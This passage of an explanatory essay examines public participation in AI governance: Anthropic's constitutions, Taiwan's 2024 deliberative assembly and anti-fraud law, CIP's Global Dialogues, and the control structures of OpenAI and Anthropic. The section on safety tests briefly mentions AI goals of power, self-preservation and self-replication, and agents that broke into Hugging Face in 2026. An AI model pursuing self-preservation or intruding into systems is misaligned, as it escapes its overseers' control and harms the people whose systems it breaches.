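In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long essay that explains the reasoning behind the values it wants Claude to have. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put its length at over 35,000 tokens, or perhaps 25,000 words. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists Askell and Carlsmith as lead authors, followed by three more people, several Claude models and "many other contributors". It also credits fifteen external reviewers, two of whom Willison noticed were Catholic clergy. The credits do not mention a public vote like the one in 2023.

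The new format may be part of the reason. People on Polis can vote on "Choose the response that is most respectful" in a few seconds, but they can't do that with a 25,000-word argument. Anthropic has moved away from the kind of document that CIP built its public process for, so a new process would have to work differently. For example, an assembly could debate a few of the essay's hardest choices and leave the drafting to Anthropic.

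Anthropic has since consulted far more people about AI in general. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a March 2026 study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users talked about how they used AI, what they hoped for and what they feared. They came from 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*. The study included about 80 times as many people as the 2023 experiment, but they were all customers, and they answered questions about their lives rather than voting on rules. It came out two months after the constitution.

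Both companies have also turned to religious leaders. PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) reports that executives believe laboratories can't answer moral questions about AI alone. An anthropologist warns in Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) that this approach can favor some traditions and distort others. A cleric may know a tradition deeply without representing its members.

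Fortune also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as wanting ChatGPT to reflect the "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. Someone has to choose the weights, and that choice can change the result. In the Polis example, statement B wins if every person has equal weight, but statement A wins if the two groups have equal weight.

### The charge of participation-washing

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for consultation that makes a decision look democratic while the organizer keeps all the power. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of it in a 2020 paper on machine learning. They also worried about organizers who take people's time and knowledge and give little back.

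The companies' exercises are open to this charge. Participants in the Anthropic project read that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", and that the chatbot "will be widely used". Their work led to an experimental model and a single principle in a product. In a December 2023 policy memo, also called *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic claimed that the method increases representation, accountability and transparency. The transparency claim is fair, since the team published its data, code and both constitutions. Accountability is much harder to see, because participants had no way to make Anthropic use their constitution or even explain why it hadn't.

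The researchers anticipated some of this criticism. Huang and colleagues write that they take seriously the risk of invoking "democratic legitimacy", and they avoid claiming that their participants spoke for the whole American public. They also warn that their work could do harm by distracting people from the need for public input on how companies are run. OpenAI likewise lists legitimacy among the limitations of its 2025 study, because people may find a heavily automated process hard to understand or trust. It still describes such work as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, even though its own staff can overrule the survey's results.

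CIP answers that public input must be "tied to actual decision-making". In its report on the OpenAI assembly, it recommends that outside organizations run such processes under written agreements with the companies, or under independent governance like that of Meta's Oversight Board. It also defends experiments as a necessary beginning, because nobody will hand real decisions to an untried method. This defense is reasonable for a first experiment, but it weakens each year that the companies keep making the decisions themselves. CIP has since conceded, in its Mozilla Foundation profile, that oversight exists in principle while "usable leverage remains limited".

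"Washing" implies an intention to deceive, which the record doesn't support. A company that wanted only good publicity is unlikely to have announced that its first models were "annoying" and apologized when someone typed "hey", or that it had probably used the wrong prompts. The Claude 3 principle and the changes to the Model Spec also show that the public had some influence. The better criticism is that the public had the most influence where the companies had the least to lose. Participants could change something only when they disagreed with a company, and the company then decided whether they were right.

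### Was participation free?

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* takes the public model's equal or better results as pointing the way to more democratic AI. With some help from moderators, 1,000 strangers on the internet produced a sensible list of rules, and the chatbot trained on it worked. These results do count against one serious objection, that such a list might be incoherent, extreme or useless for training.

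The two models' equal scores on MMLU and GSM8K are weak evidence that participation doesn't slow progress. Models get most of their knowledge and mathematical skill from the text they are first trained on, which was the same for both. A constitution is applied later and mainly affects tone, values and what a model refuses to do. A badly designed one could still damage a model, as the early apologetic versions showed, but these two constitutions were similar in length and style and shared half their ideas, so similar scores were likely.

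The safety tests were also narrow. They measured offensive or harmful answers and social bias, whereas CIP's whitepaper also raised catastrophic risks. The last 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles deal with threats to humanity and with signs that a model has goals such as power, self-preservation or self-replication. The public constitution covers threats to humanity and attempts to control people, but not self-preservation or self-replication. This omission hardly mattered for a small chatbot in 2023, but it might have mattered a great deal for the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Experts would probably have to supply the principles that the public had not thought of.

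Participants had no say in decisions that would have required Anthropic to make large sacrifices. They did not vote on when to release a model, how much to spend on safety or whether to build a more powerful one. Progress and participation are most likely to conflict over questions like these. Close help from the method's developers also hid the practical difficulty of training the models. Anthropic doubted that outsiders could have done it without that help, so a public that wants to change a model's values still needs the company's engineers.

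A harder test would give participants a binding vote on something a company cares about. They might decide whether a chatbot should encourage people to end long conversations, which could reduce over-reliance but also revenue. Or they could set the conditions a new model must meet before release, early enough for developers to plan around them. If the company still kept pace with its rivals, CIP would have much better evidence that progress, participation and safety are compatible.

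Compared with the constitution that Anthropic's employees had already written, the public constitution made no difference to progress that the two capability tests could detect. Safety was about the same, with less social bias and very slightly less harmlessness. Participation increased, because 1,002 people had a say in the rules for an experimental chatbot, but they gained no control over Anthropic. OpenAI's 2025 study differs in much the same way from the obvious alternative, a revision of the Model Spec by staff alone. Participants' views led to some changes, and OpenAI could reject any that it thought would make its models less safe or harder to deploy.

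## Taiwan's 2024 assembly and the Global Dialogues

OpenAI and Anthropic could ignore what the public told them. In March 2024, about 450 people in Taiwan discussed AI and online deception at the invitation of a government that could turn their ideas into law. The legislature passed a law against fraud that July. CIP's largest project since then, the Global Dialogues, asks thousands of people around the world what they want from AI, but no single government or company has to respond.

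### vTaiwan and the Uber dispute

CIP's whitepaper cited Taiwan's use of Polis as a basis for legislation. This began after the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when students occupied Taiwan's legislature to protest against a trade agreement with China. Volunteer programmers, including Audrey Tang, then helped officials set up vTaiwan, a public consultation process. In a typical consultation, people used Polis to vote on one another's statements, and officials, companies and campaigners discussed the results at a meeting that anyone could watch online.

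The best-known case, in 2015, concerned Uber. Taxi drivers wanted the government to stop Uber's unlicensed drivers, while many passengers preferred its service. Participants on Polis split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but both groups agreed on points such as proper insurance and better service from ordinary taxis. In 2016, the government created a new kind of taxi that passengers book through an app and that need not be yellow. The dispute continued, and Uber suspended its service for about two months in 2017 after the government raised its fines. It came back with licensed rental cars.

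MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that vTaiwan had considered 26 issues and that about 80% had led to government action. Fewer led to new laws, because the action could also be a guideline or an administrative decision. Ministries chose which issues to bring, and probably preferred those they were willing to act on. They had no duty to follow the results and brought few issues after 2018.

### One afternoon in March 2024

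Taiwan became CIP's partner in alignment assemblies in 2023, when Tang was digital minister. That year, participants used Polis and met in Taipei and Tainan to help write a constitution for TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model. The 2024 assembly was about "information integrity", meaning whether people can rely on what they read and see online. The ministry commissioned a team at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab (Liu, 2024, *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*).

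The organizers used deliberative polling, which surveys people before and after they have studied and discussed a subject. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, it worked as follows:

1. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers from 111, the government's official number, and received 1,760 valid replies.
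2. The organizers chose participants from these to match the population by age, gender and region. They also recruited people who worked in digital industries.
3. On March 23, 447 people met online in 44 groups of about ten. Twelve of the groups consisted of digital workers.
4. Participants had a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, and watched two short videos. Each group then chose two questions for a panel of eight experts.
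5. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the discussions. The organizers counted any score above 5 as support.

The main question was whether large platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely. The other three were about how platforms should use AI to analyze threats, help users and raise standards. Software moderated the groups by managing speaking time, discouraging offensive language and encouraging quiet members to talk.

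Random invitations made the assembly more representative than a meeting open to anyone, but fewer than one in 100 recipients replied. About 88% of the participants had a college education or more, and 93% said they needed a computer or the internet for work. The organizers adjusted the results for age, gender and region, but this could not correct for education.

### What the participants supported

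| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Platforms that misuse AI and harm information integrity should pay large fines | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
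| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyze content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

The first two rows show that most participants did not choose between self-regulation and government supervision. At least 71% must have agreed both that platforms had primary responsibility and that the government did. They may have sensibly wanted both to do more, or they may have agreed because people tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes.

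Most of the support existed before the discussions, which usually lowered it slightly. Support for disclosing algorithms fell much more, perhaps because participants heard that disclosure could help scammers evade detection or that companies had a fair interest in secrecy. An ordinary poll would have found overwhelming support for this proposal, but barely half of the participants still favored it by the evening.

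Discussion made people more aware of both the benefits and the dangers of AI. The share who expected AI to have positive effects on their daily lives rose by 9 percentage points, and the share who expected negative effects rose by 19. Trust in the ministry rose by 9 points, to 68%, which gives a government a reason to hold such events whether or not it follows the advice.

### From the assembly to the anti-fraud law

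Tang has told a more dramatic story in several talks. Tang recalls that one group wanted social media to mark every advertisement as "probably scam" unless someone trustworthy had signed it digitally. Another wanted Facebook to pay the full loss if an unsigned investment ad cheated someone out of seven million dollars. A third wanted to slow down people's connections to TikTok if the company ignored Taiwan's rules. Tang says that a language model then combined the groups' ideas into a package, that more than 85% of participants were happy with it, and that all three ideas became law.

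The official results support only part of this. They do not describe a vote on a package or mention any of the three ideas. Several of their figures are close to 85%, but those figures come from separate survey questions.

In April, Tang presented the public's wishes to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tang's transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, lists three topics: labeling AI content and citing its sources, suspending accounts that persistently deceive people, and marking AI-generated images and recordings with their origin. Tang also suggested using digital signatures to show that content was genuine, which resembles the first group's idea. The three topics did not include payments to victims or slower connections.

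Some of the ideas were also older than the assembly. In 2023, Taiwan had amended its law on investment advice to make platforms share liability for fraudulent investment ads. A transcript from before the 2024 law, on the website of PDIS, the office Tang had led as a minister, describes platforms' liability for scams as already enacted in Taiwan. Under another part of these earlier rules, according to Chung and Chung's *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*, a platform had to remove a suspected investment scam within 24 hours of a police notice or pay a fine of NT$120,000.

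The government proposed a much broader law soon after the assembly. On May 9, the cabinet approved a package of anti-fraud bills, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). The legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act in July, and it took effect at the end of that month.

| Idea | Support at the assembly | In the 2024 law |
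|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated content | 89.7% | Only for ads that use AI to imitate a person |
| Suspend users who seriously deceive others | 86.9% | Yes, for suspected scam advertisers |
| Verify advertisers | One group, according to Tang | Yes |
| Make platforms pay victims | One group, according to Tang | Yes, if the platforms neglect their duties |
| Slow connections to platforms that break the rules | One group, according to Tang | Yes, for serious or persistent violations |
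| Disclose algorithms | 55.6% | No |

The package also contained measures that the assembly had not considered. It proposed longer prison sentences for fraud and wider police surveillance powers, as Taipei Times (2024) reported.

The ministry claims less than Tang does, saying only that the assembly's results matched the cabinet's draft. The government probably wanted such a law already, and the assembly gave it evidence that the public would accept one. Tang showed that evidence to legislators from different parties, which may have helped the bill pass quickly. The assembly was still only level 1 on the Democracy Levels scale, meaning that it provided input but had no control over the decision.

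Taiwan had recently failed to pass a law that would have made online services more transparent and accountable. The regulator withdrew the draft before it reached the legislature because of intense public argument, according to Lin and Yang (2023). The 2024 law may have succeeded because of the assembly, but it was also much easier to support, since it dealt mainly with fraud and paid advertising, and few people oppose restrictions on scam ads.

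### What platforms have to do

The law's advertising rules apply to large platforms, at first those of Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains that these companies must:

- appoint a legal representative if they have no office or branch in Taiwan;
- verify who publishes and pays for each ad, and disclose it;
- label ads that use AI to imitate a real person;
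- remove or block suspected scam ads within 24 hours of learning about them, and suspend the advertiser's account;
- give the police information for fraud investigations within three days;
- publish a yearly report on the ads they remove and the accounts they suspend.

A company that doesn't remove a reported ad in time could be fined up to NT$25 million (about US$780,000), according to Taipei Times (2024). It can also become liable to the people the ad cheated, who may then claim their whole loss from the company instead of from the scammer. In serious cases, the government can slow or block access to the service.

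The law also protects platforms from claims by users whom they harm while complying with it. A platform may therefore have to pay if it leaves up a scam, but not if it removes an honest ad by mistake. This gives it a reason to remove too much, which would hurt small businesses that depend on advertising. Identity checks also cost platforms money. When Tang asked the companies in April 2024 whether the plans were feasible, they said the plans were feasible but expensive.

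### Did fraud fall?

Tang says that scam ads fell by more than 90% after the identity checks took effect in January 2025, and that people in Taiwan now see almost none on Facebook or YouTube. Citing unnamed official sources, Tang also says that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% during 2025. If these figures are right, the law has been remarkably successful, even though scammers could have changed their methods to avoid it.

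Other evidence is less encouraging. In May 2025, a legislator complained that 90% of online scam messages still came from Facebook and that the ministry had been slow to act (Taipei Times, 2025). The digital minister replied that officials had handled the cases immediately and that Meta had mostly complied with the law. That month, the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million over two ads that did not disclose who was behind them. Meta's fines later reached nearly NT$20 million, according to Tang. In December, Facebook still had the most scams of any platform, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan blocks RedNote despite Facebook leading scams* (2025).

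These reports suggest that the problem was not over, though they don't refute Tang, because Facebook could have the largest share of a much smaller total. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026) reports that Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. That number could be high because Meta became better at finding scams or because scammers kept posting them. The money people lose to all kinds of fraud would be a better test of the law, since scammers who can't buy ads may turn to private messages or phone calls.

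### Blocking Xiaohongshu

On December 4, 2025, Taiwan's interior ministry ordered a one-year block on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app with about three million users in Taiwan. It relied on Article 42 of the anti-fraud law, which the legislature had recently amended (Chen, 2025, *Taiwan's Xiaohongshu Ban and the Trilemma of Platform Governance*). Police had received 1,706 complaints of fraud involving the app since January 2024, with losses of more than NT$240 million (Taipei Times, 2025). The app had also failed all 15 of the government's security tests, for reasons such as collecting too much personal data.

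The leader of Taiwan's largest opposition party said the block was censorship, according to Reuters' *Taiwan opposition says ban of China's Rednote app is censorship* (2025). Users exchanged tips for getting around it. In *Nail designs, food reviews 'not politically sensitive'*, Yip (2025) interviewed a manicurist who worried about losing access. Legal scholars writing for Verfassungsblog (2026) found the block constitutionally problematic and recommended shorter suspensions that the company could end by meeting clear conditions.

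On November 30, 2026, the government extended the block indefinitely. AFP's *Taiwan blocks Chinese app Xiaohongshu indefinitely over fraud* (2026) gives the interior ministry's figures for the 11 months before and after the block began. Reports of fraud involving the app fell by 77%, and losses fell from more than NT$125 million to just over NT$35 million. Some of the scammers may have moved to other platforms. Even if none did, the saving was about one US dollar for each of the app's three million users, so fraud alone is a weak reason to block it. Security is a better argument, because the company ignored official requests for improvements and Taiwan has good reason to worry about Chinese influence.

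The block went further than anything Tang reports from the assembly, where the group that discussed TikTok wanted to slow it down "without fully censoring" it. When people give a government new powers, they can't count on it to use only the mildest. But the assembly is not to blame for the block, which came 20 months later under an amended law. Taiwan has not become a heavily censored country either. Freedom House's *Taiwan* gave it 79 points out of 100 for internet freedom in the year to May 2025, before the Xiaohongshu block. The score was the same as the year before, though Freedom House was concerned that website blocks were too broad and not transparent enough.

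### How the Global Dialogues work

Tang joined CIP as a senior research fellow in May 2024 and later announced the Global Dialogues at an AI summit in Paris. In OpenAI's *Democratizing AI* (2025), Tang describes them as an attempt to do for 5,000 people around the world what Taiwan had done for 450.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran the 2024 pilot with Remesh, which makes software for large group discussions, and Prolific, which recruits people for paid online studies. The pilot had 1,200 participants in 68 countries and included forty questions in eight languages. CIP says it was 10 to 100 times cheaper than traditional methods, estimating that an in-person deliberative poll costs $1 million to $2 million and a global assembly more than $10 million. That would put the pilot's cost at around $100,000, or about $80 per participant. Much of the saving comes from not bringing people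 together in one place, though meeting in person is also what gives the older methods their depth.

In 2025, CIP held six rounds with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. Each round has three parts:

- **Sampling.** CIP uses stratified sampling, which means dividing the population into groups, for example by age and gender, and recruiting a set number of people from each.
- **Discussion.** Participants answer questions in their own words, often about an imagined scenario, and vote on other people's answers. AI helps to run the discussion and translates between languages. Since nobody can read thousands of answers, Remesh's software uses the votes people do cast to estimate how they would have voted on the rest.
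- **Aggregation.** CIP looks for answers that are popular overall and for "bridging" answers that appeal to groups that otherwise disagree, much as Polis does. It also records minority concerns.

Participants in the Global Dialogues mostly read and vote on one another's answers, so they have less chance than members of Taiwan's small groups to question one another or change their minds during an argument. CIP found that scenarios were particularly good at helping people think through complex trade-offs.

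### Who is missing from a paid online panel?

The Collective Intelligence Project calls the Dialogues the "world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI. They do include many countries that AI companies rarely consult. But people who join a paid online panel need internet access, spare time and some confidence with computers. In poorer countries, they are likely to be younger, better educated and more urban than the general population. Stratified sampling can produce the right number of older women, for instance, but those who join may still be unusual for their age. Participants who are paid for each survey also have a reason to hurry, or to let a chatbot write their answers.

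The samples from individual countries are small as well. Six rounds with a total of 10,000 people average about 1,700 per round, or 24 per country if CIP divided them equally. Even a perfectly random sample of 24 people has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The Dialogues therefore provide better evidence about large regions than about most single countries.

CIP defends the Dialogues mainly on practical grounds. Global assemblies are too expensive to repeat every few weeks, so the realistic alternative is often to ask nobody outside a few rich countries. After the pilot, CIP said it was expanding the survey's geographic and demographic range, and it planned to start following the same people over time in 2026. It also works with local organizations, such as the Indian company Karya, whose workers have tested AI models in 11 languages. These are good reasons to run the Dialogues,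 but a cheap and frequent survey can still have the same bias each time.

### Giving up benefits and trusting machines

In the pilot, more than 75% of participants were willing to give up significant benefits, including health advances and financial support, to prevent a single actor from dominating AI. This is the Dialogues' most direct evidence on the trilemma, and it suggests that many people would accept slower progress rather than lose control to one company or country. CIP's founders hoped to avoid such sacrifices, but the whitepaper allows for them when people have considered the options and the trade-off is real.

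However, nobody who answered had to give up a medicine they needed, and people who are healthy today may feel differently when they are ill. The question also presented a sacrifice as necessary to prevent domination, so the answers could not show whether it was.

In the 2025 Dialogues, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, but only 28% thought that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. The 58% may not mean that participation matters less to people than CIP assumes. Agreeing that AI could decide better is different from wanting it to rule, and the first statement compares AI with politicians whom many people distrust.

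People also seem to separate AI from the companies that make it. Tang told the OpenAI event that participants' trust in chatbots was consistently about 30 points higher than their trust in the companies behind them. Someone can therefore oppose domination by a single company and still want advice from its chatbot. But the company controls how its chatbot behaves, so people who hand their decisions to the chatbot also give power to the company they distrust.

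A global total means little on some questions. Siddarth (2025), in *AI + Democracy*, reports that religious people were much more opposed than others to relationships between humans and AI, and that opinions varied widely by country. She concludes that different places may need different policies, but this leaves open who should set the policy for a chatbot that people use everywhere.

### Who has used the results

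CIP says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the Dialogues to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. It also says that governments in Asia, Europe and Africa used the findings when writing advisory reports and planning purchases. CIP's platform Weval turns public priorities into tests of AI models, and CIP says these tests influenced how companies adjusted and released their models in 2025.

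These claims are plausible, but none includes an example of a company changing a product or delaying a release, or of a government adopting a rule, because of the Dialogues. The clearest results are in research and education. CIP published the data and held a competition in which hundreds of people used the data for games, essays and research. The winner designed a detective game to teach young people about AI and other cultures.

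In December 2025, Siddarth explained why the influence is limited. She said that public input helps when societies disagree about values or need a definition that people will accept, such as what makes an AI system politically unbiased. But she called it "not that helpful for constraints on power", because people often lack leverage, and noted that CIP's partners had taken part voluntarily. CIP now wants public input to become a routine part of decisions to release or buy AI models by 2027. That would require a government or company to commit to acting on the input.

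Taiwan's ministry had some of that leverage. It became the regulator of large advertising platforms in the same week as its April 2024 meeting with the technology companies, as Tang told them. The companies had to take the discussion seriously because the ministry would soon help to write and enforce the rules. Meta's representative praised public deliberation and agreed that labels were important, but pointed out that AI-generated content is not always harmful.

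Taiwan's assembly is best compared with the same government writing an anti-fraud law on its own. The law would probably have been similar, since its main ideas already existed, though it might have passed more slowly. Safety from scam ads would then have ended up about the same. Participation would have been lower, because 447 people would have had no say, though the assembly gave none of them control over the law or how officials used it. Progress in AI would hardly have differed, since the law regulates advertising rather than research.

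The Global Dialogues are best compared with an ordinary international opinion poll. They were a better form of input because they gave participants more chance to explain themselves and react to others. They have had no visible effect on progress or safety, because no one with power over either had agreed to follow the results.

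## Who owns and controls the companies that build AI

The second half of the whitepaper is about institutions, because CIP's founders thought public input would achieve little unless someone with power acted on it.

The Collective Intelligence Project objected most to startups funded by venture capital. A venture fund buys shares in many young companies, expects most to fail, and relies on a few enormous successes to cover the losses. It needs to turn its shares into cash within about a decade, usually when the company is sold or listed on a stock exchange. Directors who answer to such a fund have little reason to give up growth to benefit people who own no shares.

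### The company CIP meant to build

CIP's first pilot was going to be the "CI Corporation", a company with capped returns. For example, under a tenfold cap, an investor who puts in $10 million can receive at most $100 million. If the stake becomes worth $500 million, the other $400 million goes to the company's public purpose. If it reaches only $60 million, the investor keeps all of it.

A cap on returns costs investors more than it first appears to, because their gains on successful companies have to cover their losses on failed ones. For example, suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies. Fifteen fail, four return $20 million each, and one stake becomes worth $500 million.

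| | No cap | Tenfold cap | 32-fold cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the four modest successes | $80 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| From the one big success | $500 million | $100 million | $320 million |
| Total back on $200 million | $580 million | $180 million | $400 million |
| To the public purpose | $0 | $400 million | $180 million |

With a tenfold cap, the fund loses money on a portfolio that would otherwise have nearly tripled in value. With a 32-fold cap, it doubles its money and $180 million still goes to the public purpose. A cap can therefore work, but early investors need a high one.

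A cap also shares out money but not power, so the public purpose could receive $400 million while the public had no say in what the company built.

The Collective Intelligence Project wanted several new kinds of company running within 18 months, by around August 2024. There is no sign that it ever built the CI Corporation, which appears in the whitepaper and in *Launching the Collective Intelligence Project* but not among the organization's experiments for 2024. It listed two papers on ownership instead, although its founders had promised pilots over papers. Money may be part of the explanation, since a nonprofit trying to raise $200,000 could hardly finance a technology company.

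### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, had already tried capped returns on a much larger scale. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Under a 100-fold cap, the investor in the earlier example who put in $10 million could have kept up to $1 billion, so none of the $500 million would have gone to the public purpose.

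In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. The board gave in within days. Altman returned, and directors who had worried about safety left.

Legally, neither Microsoft nor the employees could overrule the board. But much of OpenAI's value lay in its employees, who were free to leave, and many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote a paper on such arrangements with Idan Reiter, told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". They may still have been right about Altman. They had the authority to remove him but lacked the support to make his removal last, and the public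 had no part in the dispute.

The caps lasted until 2025. That March, the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, which could have shrunk to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of the year. In October, OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%.

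Whether there is less money for the public purpose depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps totaled $1 trillion.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these numbers, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit until OpenAI is worth about $1.35 trillion, and worse after that. The caps were meant for the extreme case in which one company captures a huge share of the economy, and the nonprofit gave up most of its claim to the value created in that case. It did keep rights to further shares, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts at $26.8 billion of its $167 billion total at the end of 2025.

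That total makes it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. The restructuring closed only two months before the end of the year, so the next few years will be a fairer test of its giving.

The Foundation also kept control, at least formally. Bracy (2026), writing with Orson Aguilar in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that a special share gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, and that the Foundation has sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term the company's articles do not define. Bracy and Aguilar belong to a coalition that opposes OpenAI's handling of the change, but Fried has a similar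 worry. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the directors are largely overseeing themselves.

The public did gain something from the restructuring through California's attorney general, an elected official. He approved it on condition that the Foundation continue to operate as a genuine charity, and by July 2026 his office was investigating OpenAI. This fits Himmelreich's preference for existing democratic institutions better than CIP's search for new ones. The agreement may not be permanent. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to go public in June 2026, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement because investors disliked its structure.

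### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for longer and has a different kind of guardian. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), a law professor gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors had a duty to accept such a high offer even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

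Directors don't have to use that legal freedom. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic acknowledged that the law does not make directors accountable to the general public. It created the trust to give them a reason to consider more than stockholders' returns. Five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic would gradually gain the power to elect and remove most of its board. They would focus on extreme events rather than ordinary business, for instance by ensuring that Anthropic's leaders have reason to check a new model for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

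Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The table combines details from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Who | Voting power | Right to profits from these shares |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| The seven founders, through a joint company | 50.1% of votes on most other matters, including the other three directors | No |
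| Public shareholders | The remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| Employees | A few limited matters | No |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The founders also own ordinary shares. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, those votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Otherwise, as Anthropic warned buyers in its filing, public shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote.

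The trust has limits too. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, who helped design it, explain that:

- Anthropic can withhold some information from the trustees, such as customers' confidential data;
- trustees choose their own successors, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive;
- Anthropic and large, long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce the trust's terms, a right the lawyers do not mention for the public;
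- a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

A further limit came with the public offering. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, a board committee can reject one of the trust's four directors and put the choice to an employee vote. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee.

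Critics have worried most about the stockholders' power to override the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not disclosed how large a majority an override would require. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later reading of the company's charter, found that the trust would be well protected against changes to the charter once it elected most of the board, but expressed uncertainty about the separate trust agreement. That agreement was still private in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

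Fried likes the override because he thinks trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will avoid reckless decisions. His example of the danger is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors ended the license of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to the brand in Israel and the territories it controls, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

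The same override is a weakness for the public, because investors would be most tempted to use it when safety became expensive. If the founders' new votes count toward the supermajority, investors can no longer dismiss the trust unless the founders agree.

The trust has so far survived Anthropic's need for capital. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its public offering and a private sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). But the trust has not faced a serious public conflict between safety and profit, and it has given the public no control. The current trustees are a global health leader, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. They may be excellent judges of humanity's interests, but the public didn't choose them and can't remove them.

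### What CIP proposed next

CIP called Anthropic's trust "a promising early step" in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, which Siddarth and a colleague wrote in October 2024 with Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder. They recommend that AI companies go further by:

- giving workers a formal say, through committees, board seats or extra votes;
- creating a council of experts and members of the public, which could hold a board seat and make binding decisions;
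- placing the company under a trust with a fixed purpose, or giving an outside body a "golden share" that lets it block specific violations of the mission;
- sharing ownership of common infrastructure through cooperatives, as American banks once did with Visa.

Only the council would give ordinary people control, and only if its decisions were binding. Workers are a poor substitute for the public. The Collective Intelligence Project partly admits this when it warns that employees with a lot of money at stake may not act in the public interest. OpenAI's staff had shown the previous November how much power they already had.

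Some of the examples in *Shared Code* are weaker than they look. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021, but its shares had lost more than 95% of their value by the time the paper came out. There is no particular reason to blame the employees' votes, but Ginkgo is not good evidence that such votes help. Visa, another example, eventually switched to investor ownership.

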